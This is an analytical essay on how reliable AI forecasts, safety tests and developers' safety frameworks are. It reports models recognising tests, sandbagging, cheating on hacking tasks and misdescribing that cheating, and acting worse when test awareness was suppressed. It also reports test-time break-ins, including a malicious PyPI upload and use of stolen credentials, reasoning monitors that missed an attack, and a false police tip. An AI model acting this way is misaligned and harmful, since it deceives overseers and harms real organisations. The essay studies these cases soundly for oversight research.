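|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: 85% on SWE-bench by mid-2025 | About 75% in August 2025 | Too high |
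| Seven-month trend, March 2025: horizon of about 7 hours by November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | Far too low |
| Cotra, January 2026: 24 hours by the end of the year, probably between 15 and 40 | Up to 27 hours in November | Close |
| Cotra, weeks later: over 100 hours by the end of the year | Up to 27 hours in November | Too high so far |

The best SWE-bench score was about 64% when *AI 2027* appeared, according to a commenter on tdo's post, so progress was about half as fast as forecast.

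Cotra's January forecast had a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. After Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, Cotra decided that this forecast had been much too cautious and guessed over 100 hours instead. Judged by METR's November figure, the January forecast was more accurate than the revised one.

That verdict could still be wrong. Cotra was forecasting performance on the kind of task METR used at the time, and doubted that METR could make enough of those tasks to measure it. The November tasks were new and harder. If the same models would have scored 60 or 100 hours on the old kind, the revised forecast was closer to the truth. Bankruptcy forecasts don't have this problem, because the same courts determine the outcome throughout the year.

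Whether AI progress is ahead of or behind the *AI 2027* scenario depends heavily on the measure. In mid-2025, progress on SWE-bench was behind the scenario's schedule. In November 2026, Mowshowitz took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that progress was several months ahead of it. Twelve days later, Naam calculated that the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times those OpenAI and Google had seen in their own work. All three comparisons could be right for the measures they used, so forecasters need to specify their test before the results come in.

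Some forecasts can only be scored over many repetitions. Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026. If it doesn't, that will hardly count against the forecast, because events given a well-judged 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten. Four forecasts, all discussed because somebody found them striking, are also far too few to establish how good AI forecasters are. At most they suggest that forecasters err in both directions, so users can't assume that warnings come too early.

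### Alarms that nobody can score

Developers have applied stronger safeguards several times without establishing that a model was dangerous. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took the same kind of precaution against biological risks with its ChatGPT agent that July, and against hacking risks with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

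The lack of a biological catastrophe since the warnings doesn't show that they were false alarms. The safeguards may have prevented one, which is the same as Beaver's problem with rescued firms, or perhaps nobody dangerous tried to cause one. The developers also didn't say how long their warnings applied, so if a model two years later does turn out to help novices make weapons, people could disagree about whether the 2025 warning was false or early.

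An auditor who expresses substantial doubt about a company has found something wrong with it, whereas a statement that a dangerous capability can't be ruled out may reflect the limits of the test. METR, for example, couldn't find an upper limit for Mythos 5 because its tasks were too easy. If developers raised an alarm whenever tests were too easy, they would soon be raising one for every new model, and the alarm would no longer distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

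The case for precaution rests on costs. Suppose safeguards cost a developer $100 million a year, a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and the safeguards would prevent one catastrophe in ten. The developer pays for the safeguards whether or not the danger is real, so they are worth having when

p × 0.1 × $1 trillion > $100 million,

where *p* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that the unprotected model would cause. The break-even point is a probability of 0.1%. Few tests could show that the risk is lower than one in a thousand, so a developer that waits for proof of danger will usually wait too long. Abilities are also growing quickly, which means that an alarm raised slightly too soon may cost only a few months of unnecessary safeguards.

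Critics can accept the formula but dispute the numbers. If a competitor offers a similar model without protection, attackers will use that one, and the share of catastrophes prevented falls towards zero. If that share is one in a thousand instead of one in ten, the break-even probability rises to 10%. Filters also block legitimate biologists and security researchers, a harm that may not appear in the developer's accounts. A company that announces its product is too dangerous to release freely also gets publicity for how powerful the product is. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that fixed tests could be "overly conservative relative to the actual threshold of concern".

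Trials can test part of the claim. In a small trial Anthropic ran before releasing Opus 4, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The trial tested only planning. In 2025 the research group Active Site tested laboratory work by having 153 novices attempt tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of those with AI help completed the core steps, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain.

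The laboratory result supports the critics, at least for models from mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. When the researchers later combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. A trial in which about one person in 17 succeeds can't reliably detect a difference of that size. The participants were also novices, and newer models may help more.

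Warnings about hacking are easier to check than biological ones, because researchers can let a model attack copies of real software without hurting anyone. Such tests allowed Epoch AI to conclude that Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview was well founded for exploiting flaws but less clearly so for finding them. A biological warning that amounts to "we cannot rule it out" can almost never be proved wrong. It would be easier to score if the developer stated what it expected a trial to find, and by when. For example, the developer might predict that within a year novices with an unprotected model would complete a harmless version of the work twice as often as novices without one.

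## How far AI test results can be relied on

A test of a dangerous capability can produce a miss, where a score that is too low may leave a dangerous model without safeguards, or a false alarm, where the score is too high. Developers also run *behaviour tests*, which check whether a model lies, sabotages work or breaks rules when it has the chance. The same problem can affect the two kinds of test differently.

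| Problem | Capability test | Behaviour test |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the test | Hides danger if the model then holds back | Usually hides danger |
| The model underperforms on purpose | Hides danger | Reveals danger, if testers notice |
| The model cheats on the task | Exaggerates danger | Reveals danger, if testers notice |
| The questions were in the training data | Exaggerates danger | Hides danger if the model learnt the expected behaviour |
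| Testers get too little out of the model | Hides danger | Hides danger |
| The developer chooses what to publish | Usually hides danger | Usually hides danger |

A safety margin helps when scores are too low, but it makes false alarms more common when they are too high.

### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests many leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes a result for an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a behaviour test) in 96% of runs in one test.

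When a model suspects a test in about 96% of runs, testers can learn very little about how it behaves when it doesn't. Only about 40 of every 1,000 runs would be free of that suspicion. Even if the model behaved well in all 40, its true rate of bad behaviour in such runs could be as high as 7%.

The 96% figure doesn't show that the model concluded it was in a test, or that it acted differently as a result. Someone can wonder whether a phone call is a scam and carry on as normal. The figure also doesn't show how often the model has the same thought in ordinary work. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's tasks is a test, and the model considers that it might be in a test in 96% of tests and 10% of ordinary tasks. By the precision formula, only about 1% of the tasks that prompted this thought would be tests. A model that behaved well whenever it had the thought would also behave well in a tenth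 of its ordinary work, but the tests would provide almost no evidence about its behavior in the other nine tenths.

A model's written reasoning may not show its every suspicion, because models can do more and more without writing anything down. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best in AISI's tests was about 6 minutes.

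Anthropic therefore also examines its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that recognising the test seems to have shaped a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The 43% is compatible with AISI's 96% because it comes from different tests and leaves out suspicions that made no difference. But cheema objects that Anthropic hardly reports how the recognition changed the model's behaviour. The model might have dropped a plan to cheat, or just remarked that the setting looked artificial.

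Researchers can study how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour by changing that awareness. akulakov reports in *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning* that Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising tests in Claude Mythos Preview. The model then cooperated with misuse and deceived people more often, though the effect was small but consistent. The suppression might also have disturbed something else, so the experiment doesn't settle whether recognising tests made the model behave better.

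A 2025 study trained models not to scheme, meaning not to pursue hidden aims. According to the research roundup *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25*, the training greatly reduced their covert actions, but part of the improvement came from the models recognising that they were being tested. In a similar case, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during an AISI test, and newer models behaved better in replays of the incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

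Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so such a test does not necessarily exaggerate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised is much weaker evidence, like a confident statement in a company's annual report.

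Testers can make their tests harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company, with chances to sabotage safety research. AISI reports that models considered the possibility of a test substantially less often in this simulation than in Petri, the Anthropic testing tool that AISI built it on. AISI also ran the simulation with summaries of tasks its own staff had given Claude Code, a programming assistant. If a model still recognises the test when the task comes from real use, something else in the simulation must be revealing the test, and testers can look for it.

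### Deliberate underperformance

A model that deliberately does badly on a test (*sandbagging*) could score below a capability threshold it has actually crossed. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI's December 2025 report found that models could sometimes sandbag when instructed to, but found no evidence of them doing it spontaneously.

The lack of evidence is reassuring only if testers would notice deliberate underperformance. AISI tested this in an "auditing game", also published in December 2025, which evaluated ten detection methods. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform under certain conditions. A second team couldn't reliably identify them. Briefly training the models on the test task brought the underperforming ones up to their full ability. But it sometimes improved the other models too,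 so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been trained to underperform.

This is fairly good news for a developer that only wants to know what a model can do, because the extra training gives a more realistic score whatever the reason for the first one. It is less helpful for deciding whether to trust the model. The experiment also used models that people had trained to underperform, and a model that started underperforming by itself might be easier or harder to catch.

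### Cheating on the task

In a typical hacking test, a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. If it looks up the answer on the internet instead, its score exaggerates its hacking ability.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models did not consistently try more often. When asked about it, the models did not always admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI's staff therefore review transcripts by hand before publishing a score. They know of no cheating that has inflated a published result, but they may have missed some.

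Cheating can raise test scores substantially. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times too high.

Kouremetis contrasts this with an earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST, which found cheating in only 0.3% of its records from another set of hacking tests. Kouremetis's rate on the same basis is about 15% of all attempts, or 50 times as high. NIST searched records it had collected for other purposes, and warned that its search could miss cases. A low cheating rate may therefore mean only that the search was not thorough.

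The strictest instructions not to cheat reduced the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more often.

### A public ranking of cheating

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. It measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The company counts a run as cheating if the model tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. In one case, a model that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from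 InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
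| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Small differences among the top models probably mean little. An average of 0.8% could come from a model that cheated a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. The gap between 1% and 60% is far too big to be luck. Google DeepMind's three models also scored very differently, so a buyer can't judge a model by its developer.

The cheating rates measured in a test might be quite different in other settings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents based on six leading models. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and got away with it, 94% cheated too, although they rarely did so alone. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model that rarely cheats when tested alone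 could therefore cheat often in a team.

A public ranking gives developers a reason to reduce cheating, but they may reduce it only in situations like the ones in the ranking. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't train a model on the exact scenarios. But they know the definition of cheating and could train on similar tasks. Models might also learn to recognise Gray Swan's style of scenario, and then a falling cheating score would partly reflect their awareness of being tested.

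Gray Swan could check for this by regularly adding scenarios unlike the old ones. If a model cheated in 1% of runs on the old scenarios and 20% on the new ones, its good score on the old ones would mostly reflect familiarity with them. If it rarely cheated on either, the ranking would probably have made models more honest.

### Familiar questions and weak testing

*Contamination* means that a model's training data included a test's questions or answers. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the problems in a 100-problem test, but its training data included the answers to 25 of them. If it reproduces all 25 answers and solves 40% of the rest, it scores 55 instead of 40. In a behaviour test, contamination can make a model look safer than it is, because a model trained on the scenario may give the response the testers want. Keeping questions private prevents most contamination, but then outsiders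 can't check whether the questions are any good.

Testers who give a model too little time, poor tools or badly worded instructions will underestimate its capabilities, and a determined user may get more out of it than they did.

The risk also depends on how many times an attacker tries. Gray Swan reports that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons gets past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% of the time and those of Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, ten attempts would succeed at least once about a quarter of the time with Astra and nearly half the time with Neon. The real figures may be lower, since a model that resists one attempt will often resist similar ones. But *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes a public contest in which contestants eventually broke the safeguards of every agent, although only about one chat in 25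 led to a violation. Zou argues that fixed tests create a false sense of security because, unlike real attackers, they don't adapt.

### What developers choose to publish

Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from developers' own tests, as InternetUA points out. A developer can mislead readers without publishing a false number. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time, and its developer runs ten tests of 100 cases each. The lowest of the ten results will typically be about 2%. If the developer publishes only that result, readers have no way to know about the other nine. Early bankruptcy studies suffered from the same search bias, but an AI developer may introduce it on purpose.

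Outside testers are the usual remedy, but they often depend on the developer for information. METR (2026) had ten working days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment. That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both assessments rest largely on the same information. METR was not paid for the work, so it at least avoids the suspicion that fees create about company auditors.

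Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a vetoed review would never have been published, so readers can't tell from published reviews how often developers block them. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future.

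Developers can also choose who tests a model. Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). AISI tested the next version, Mythos 5.2, before its release.

Developers do publish some results that count against them. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

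### How this differs from manipulated accounts

When managers manipulate accounts, they distort the report but not the company's actual finances. The company's bank balance stays the same when an auditor arrives, and the auditor can ask the bank to confirm it. An AI developer can also distort its reports, by leaving out bad results. But a model may behave differently because it is being tested, so even an honest developer can publish a misleading result. Independent testing solves only the problem of distorted reporting. AISI has nothing to sell, and in 96% of its runs the model still considered that it might be in a test.

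Managers of failing companies usually want profits to look higher, so distortions in their accounts tend to go one way. AI test scores can be distorted in either direction, because cheating makes a model look more capable and deliberate underperformance makes it look less capable. Developers also have conflicting interests, since customers want a capable model and regulators want a safe one. Readers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that every score is too high.

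Bankruptcy researchers could measure how much bad accounts matter because companies later restated them. The nearest equivalent for AI is Kouremetis's audit, which corrected a pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Nobody has a similar correction for tests that a model recognised.

On the other hand, AI testers can run experiments that auditors cannot. They can start the same model from the same point thousands of times and change a single detail, as Vaid did with the records that agents saw. Comparing successive models in the same test is also informative. AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and was more likely to misrepresent its reasoning in its outputs. Claude Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. AISI warns that it tested few scenarios and that evaluation awareness may have affected the results.

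Testers can also examine a model's internal workings, which could reveal test awareness that doesn't appear in its written reasoning. This requires more access than outsiders usually get. For Mythos 5.1, METR could send the model tasks and read its written reasoning, but Anthropic's staff made the internal measurements.

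## Signs of declining safety at AI developers

Outsiders can detect declining safety only by comparing a company's conduct with its own past. A company that has always tested very little is not becoming less safe, though it may be more dangerous than a company whose safety is declining.

The table lists the signs that researchers, journalists and regulators use.

| Sign | Who can see it | How often | Innocent explanation |
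|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker commitments | Anyone who compares versions of a framework | At each revision | The old commitment was badly designed |
| Missed commitments | Anyone, if the promise was to publish something; otherwise mostly staff | At each release | The wording allowed an exception |
| Shorter testing | Staff and outside testers | At each release | Automated tests run faster |
| Late or missing safety reports | Anyone | At each release | The release was only a trial |
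| Departures of safety staff | Colleagues; outsiders if the person speaks up | All the time | Ordinary turnover |
| Employees' warnings | Whoever the employee tells | Rarely | The employee lost a reasonable argument |
| Incidents | The developer, a tester or the victim | Irregularly | The company ran more tests or searched harder |
| Slow disclosure | Anyone, once the dates are public | After each incident | The company was warning victims first |

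Missing reports are the easiest sign to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its test results, although xAI's framework promised to share such results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a model card for it until about three weeks later, explaining that the release was experimental. A late model card, like late company accounts, is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that the company is hiding anything.

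Shorter testing times are hard to interpret. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both could be true. An outsider would need to know how many tests the company ran, and how thoroughly, to tell whether the testing was efficient or rushed.

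Departures of safety researchers attract more attention than they usually deserve. Suppose a company has 50 safety researchers and 15% of them leave each year for ordinary reasons. Three or more will leave in the same month about once every three years. Across nine such companies, this will happen about every four months, and each time it will look like a mass departure. What people say when they leave is more informative. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had come second to products.

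Most employees say nothing in public, possibly because of their contracts. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns, and that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many AI risks involve nothing illegal. Anthropic's framework scored 90% for its protections, which include anonymous reporting and a promise not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns. OpenAI's scored 25%, because it mentioned a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate. Differences between companies in how much staff complain publicly may therefore reflect how free they are to speak.

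### Scoring the frameworks

SaferAI, the research group that did the framework study, scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company. Each criterion gets one of seven scores, including 0% if the company's framework doesn't mention it, 10% if it barely does, 50% if it covers it moderately well and 100% if nobody could reasonably ask for more. SaferAI weights the criteria within each area by importance, then averages the four areas. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in the four areas, for an overall score of 34%, the highest of the 12. The median was 18%, and the lowest was Cohere's 8%.

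SaferAI took its standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores were to be expected. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, which is a more practical comparison. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Companies with less capable models can also promise more, because they are less likely to have to keep their promises.

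The companies were weakest at risk analysis, which covers measurable signs of danger, or *risk indicators*, and their thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were best at describing thresholds in words, but they scored only 50%. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds. OpenAI set one of the few numerical thresholds, for AI that improves itself. It is an improvement as large as the step from its o1 model to o3, achieved in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024 and sustained for several months.

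Most companies watch only their own models. Ten of the 12 scored 10% or less on tracking outside changes, such as attackers becoming more skilled. A model can become more dangerous even if its abilities stay the same, because misusing it can become easier.

Companies set even fewer measurable standards for their safeguards. None scored above 10% for stating measures such as the share of attempts to bypass its filters that may succeed. No company said what probability of a given harm it would accept. xAI specified a size of harm, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, but gave no probability, so nobody can check whether its decisions are consistent with that standard.

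SaferAI scored only the text of the frameworks, so a careless company could raise its score by writing a better document, and one that takes safety seriously but publishes little would score badly. The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's May 2025 policy got 100% for stating how often the company would test its models, but its current policy doesn't contain the same schedule.

### The AI Safety Index

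The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. An independent panel of experts grades companies in six areas, using public evidence and a voluntary company survey (Cumming, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, 2025). The latest edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index*, from July 2026, uses 37 indicators. Ten concern information sharing, so a company can improve its grade by being open about its problems.

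Grades use the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 points, a B 3.0 and an F 0. The table shows the five companies that lead in capabilities, according to SaferAI.

| Company | SaferAI framework score | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Grade in winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ (2.66) | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ (1.32) | D |
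| xAI | 16% | F (0.65) | D |

OpenAI's lower grade means little, because the company missed a C+ by 0.02 points. xAI's grade fell further, which moved it from fourth place to seventh. Of the eight companies in both editions, four got a lower grade in July and only Meta got a higher one.

Every company did badly on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. Kulp (2025) reported in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI also had some of the worst possible grades in this area in the previous edition.

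SaferAI rates Meta one point above Google DeepMind, mainly because Meta's framework describes specific ways a model could cause a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The index, which draws on wider evidence, puts Google DeepMind well ahead. SaferAI's rating is more useful for learning what a company has promised, and the index for getting a general impression of its conduct. Neither score is a certification that a particular model behaves safely in use, a point eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) makes about the index.

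### Do the ratings predict anything?

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether either rating predicts later incidents. SaferAI suggests that future research could compare companies' commitments with their practice, which would be a first step.

In the summer of 2026, within about three months of the index's publication, all four of the highest-rated companies reported that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. Taken literally, the index failed this unplanned test, but those companies also build some of the most capable models, run many hacking tests and publish more about them. A lower-rated company might have had the same incidents and not noticed or not reported them. Researchers who used restated accounts to study bankruptcy had a similar difficulty, because they could count only the errors that somebody had found.

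A fair test would fix the ratings in advance, define an incident, and have every company search its records equally hard. Researchers would then compare incidents per 100,000 test runs, because a company that runs more tests has more chances to fail. Even nine companies could provide some evidence. If three of them later had incidents, a ranking with no predictive value would have only a 1 in 84 chance of placing those three at the bottom. But a fairly good ranking would be hard to distinguish from luck. Until someone runs such a test, neither rating has a known miss rate or precision.

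### Commitments loosened and tightened

Changes to a framework are easier to interpret than a single score, because they compare a company with itself.

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 promised outside testing of its safeguards. The final version, in August, said only that xAI "may" give outside testers access to certain documents. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately of certain threats became "we may notify". The final version also dropped the draft's capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, was already above the draft's thresholds for hacking. They may have been badly chosen, but xAI did not explain the change, and dropping a limit after a model has passed it is about as suspicious as a framework revision can be.

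Google DeepMind loosened several commitments in September 2025. One threshold had been AI that could roughly double the 2020–24 pace of AI research. It is now AI "substantially accelerating" that research from historical rates. The company had said it would update its analyses of a model's safety, but now says they "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. But the same revision added AI that manipulates people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale to the list of dangers, and Google DeepMind was the only company SaferAI found that covers all four main kinds of risk it looked for.

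OpenAI also made its safety framework stronger in some ways and weaker in others. In the April 2025 version, it dropped a promise from the first version, published in 2023, to have a team look for new kinds of risk. The 2025 version describes several dangers in more detail, including models that underperform on purpose or copy themselves. It also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection.

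The most prominent change came in February 2026, when Anthropic retreated from its original promise to pause. Unlike xAI, Anthropic published long explanations. SaferAI refers to the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's risk assessments, because staff who know that a certain finding would stop the company's work have a reason not to reach it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has argued that fixed thresholds put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors carry on. Anthropic also took on new duties, including regular risk reports.

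The argument about competitors is reasonable for each company, but it can lower everyone's standards. If four companies each promise to be no more dangerous than the least careful of the others, one careless release allows the other three to relax their standards, and nothing in the rule makes them tighten them again. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

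Looser wording also makes missed commitments a less useful sign. If a company changes "will publish its test results" to "may publish its test results", it can withhold them without breaking a commitment. Missed commitments could therefore become rarer while safety gets worse, so it makes sense to count the commitments a company makes as well as the ones it misses.

### Models in other people's systems

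On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during tests several of its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own records. On 30 July it reported that in 141,006 test runs it had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models were told they had no internet access during these simulated break-ins, but that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. The models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, according to PBS.

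Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, registering an account on PyPI, the public site from which most programmers install Python software, and uploading a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that the internet they could see was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the model's surroundings were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. The company blames its earlier mistake partly on its hurry to disclose. Companies that publish quickly will sometimes have to correct themselves, and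 such corrections should not count heavily against them.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. None had included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs about whether the target was real. One of the company's newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's written reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor classified the target as simulated on the basis of that reasoning.

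The first search had also missed some records, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR. They revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic filter picked out and found nothing else as serious, though there could still have been less serious cases among them.

Other developers had similar accidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

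AISI, an outside tester, found the attack on a real software project mentioned earlier. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's first search had found about one incident per 47,000 runs. The two rates can't be compared directly because the models, tests and internet access differed, but the gap shows how much an incident count depends on where people look.

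These incidents do not by themselves show that safety was declining. The fourth happened in January, so the weakness existed before the disclosures. More capable models will also find more ways out of a badly sealed test, even if the developer is as careful as before. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, that model did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic warns that before every harmful action, the newer models' output correctly stated that they were in a simulation.

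The companies' response is also evidence. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of the riskier training. OpenAI committed to pausing one kind of training for two weeks. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in hacking tests.

### The false tip and the price of candour

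On 18 July, Anthropic had its small Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October.

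Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days later, grouped the case with others in which models had submitted forms or worked around restrictions. The company considered these cases much less serious than the break-ins and said their effects were minimal.

One News Page's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Going by the dates, the delay was 81 days.

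| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it told outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest of the first three break-ins | April 2026 | After 23 July | Public report on 30 July |
| Fourth break-in | January 2026 | August | Public report on 9 September |
| False murder tip | 18 July 2026 | By 7 October | Police on 7 October, public on 9 October |

Most of the delay in disclosing the break-ins, at least, came before anyone at Anthropic knew about them. The company disclosed the first three about a week after it started looking, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for around three months. A letter published by the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, criticises Anthropic for that gap and for starting its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. It also complains that the company refused to give members of Congress information they had requested.

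A common defence of Anthropic is that its candour makes it look worse than companies that stay silent. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents in a year. The first searches thoroughly and publishes the eight it finds, while the second hardly searches and publishes one. Anyone who counts published incidents will conclude that the second is eight times safer, and the first will learn to search less. After an earlier Anthropic disclosure, Goldman (2025) argued in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* that people need to understand such reports as well as hear about them.

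Some observers doubt that disclosure hurts the company. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst's joke that Anthropic was boasting of having hacked more companies than OpenAI. A break-in does advertise a model's abilities, but a false tip about a murder doesn't, so advertising can't explain why Anthropic disclosed the tip.

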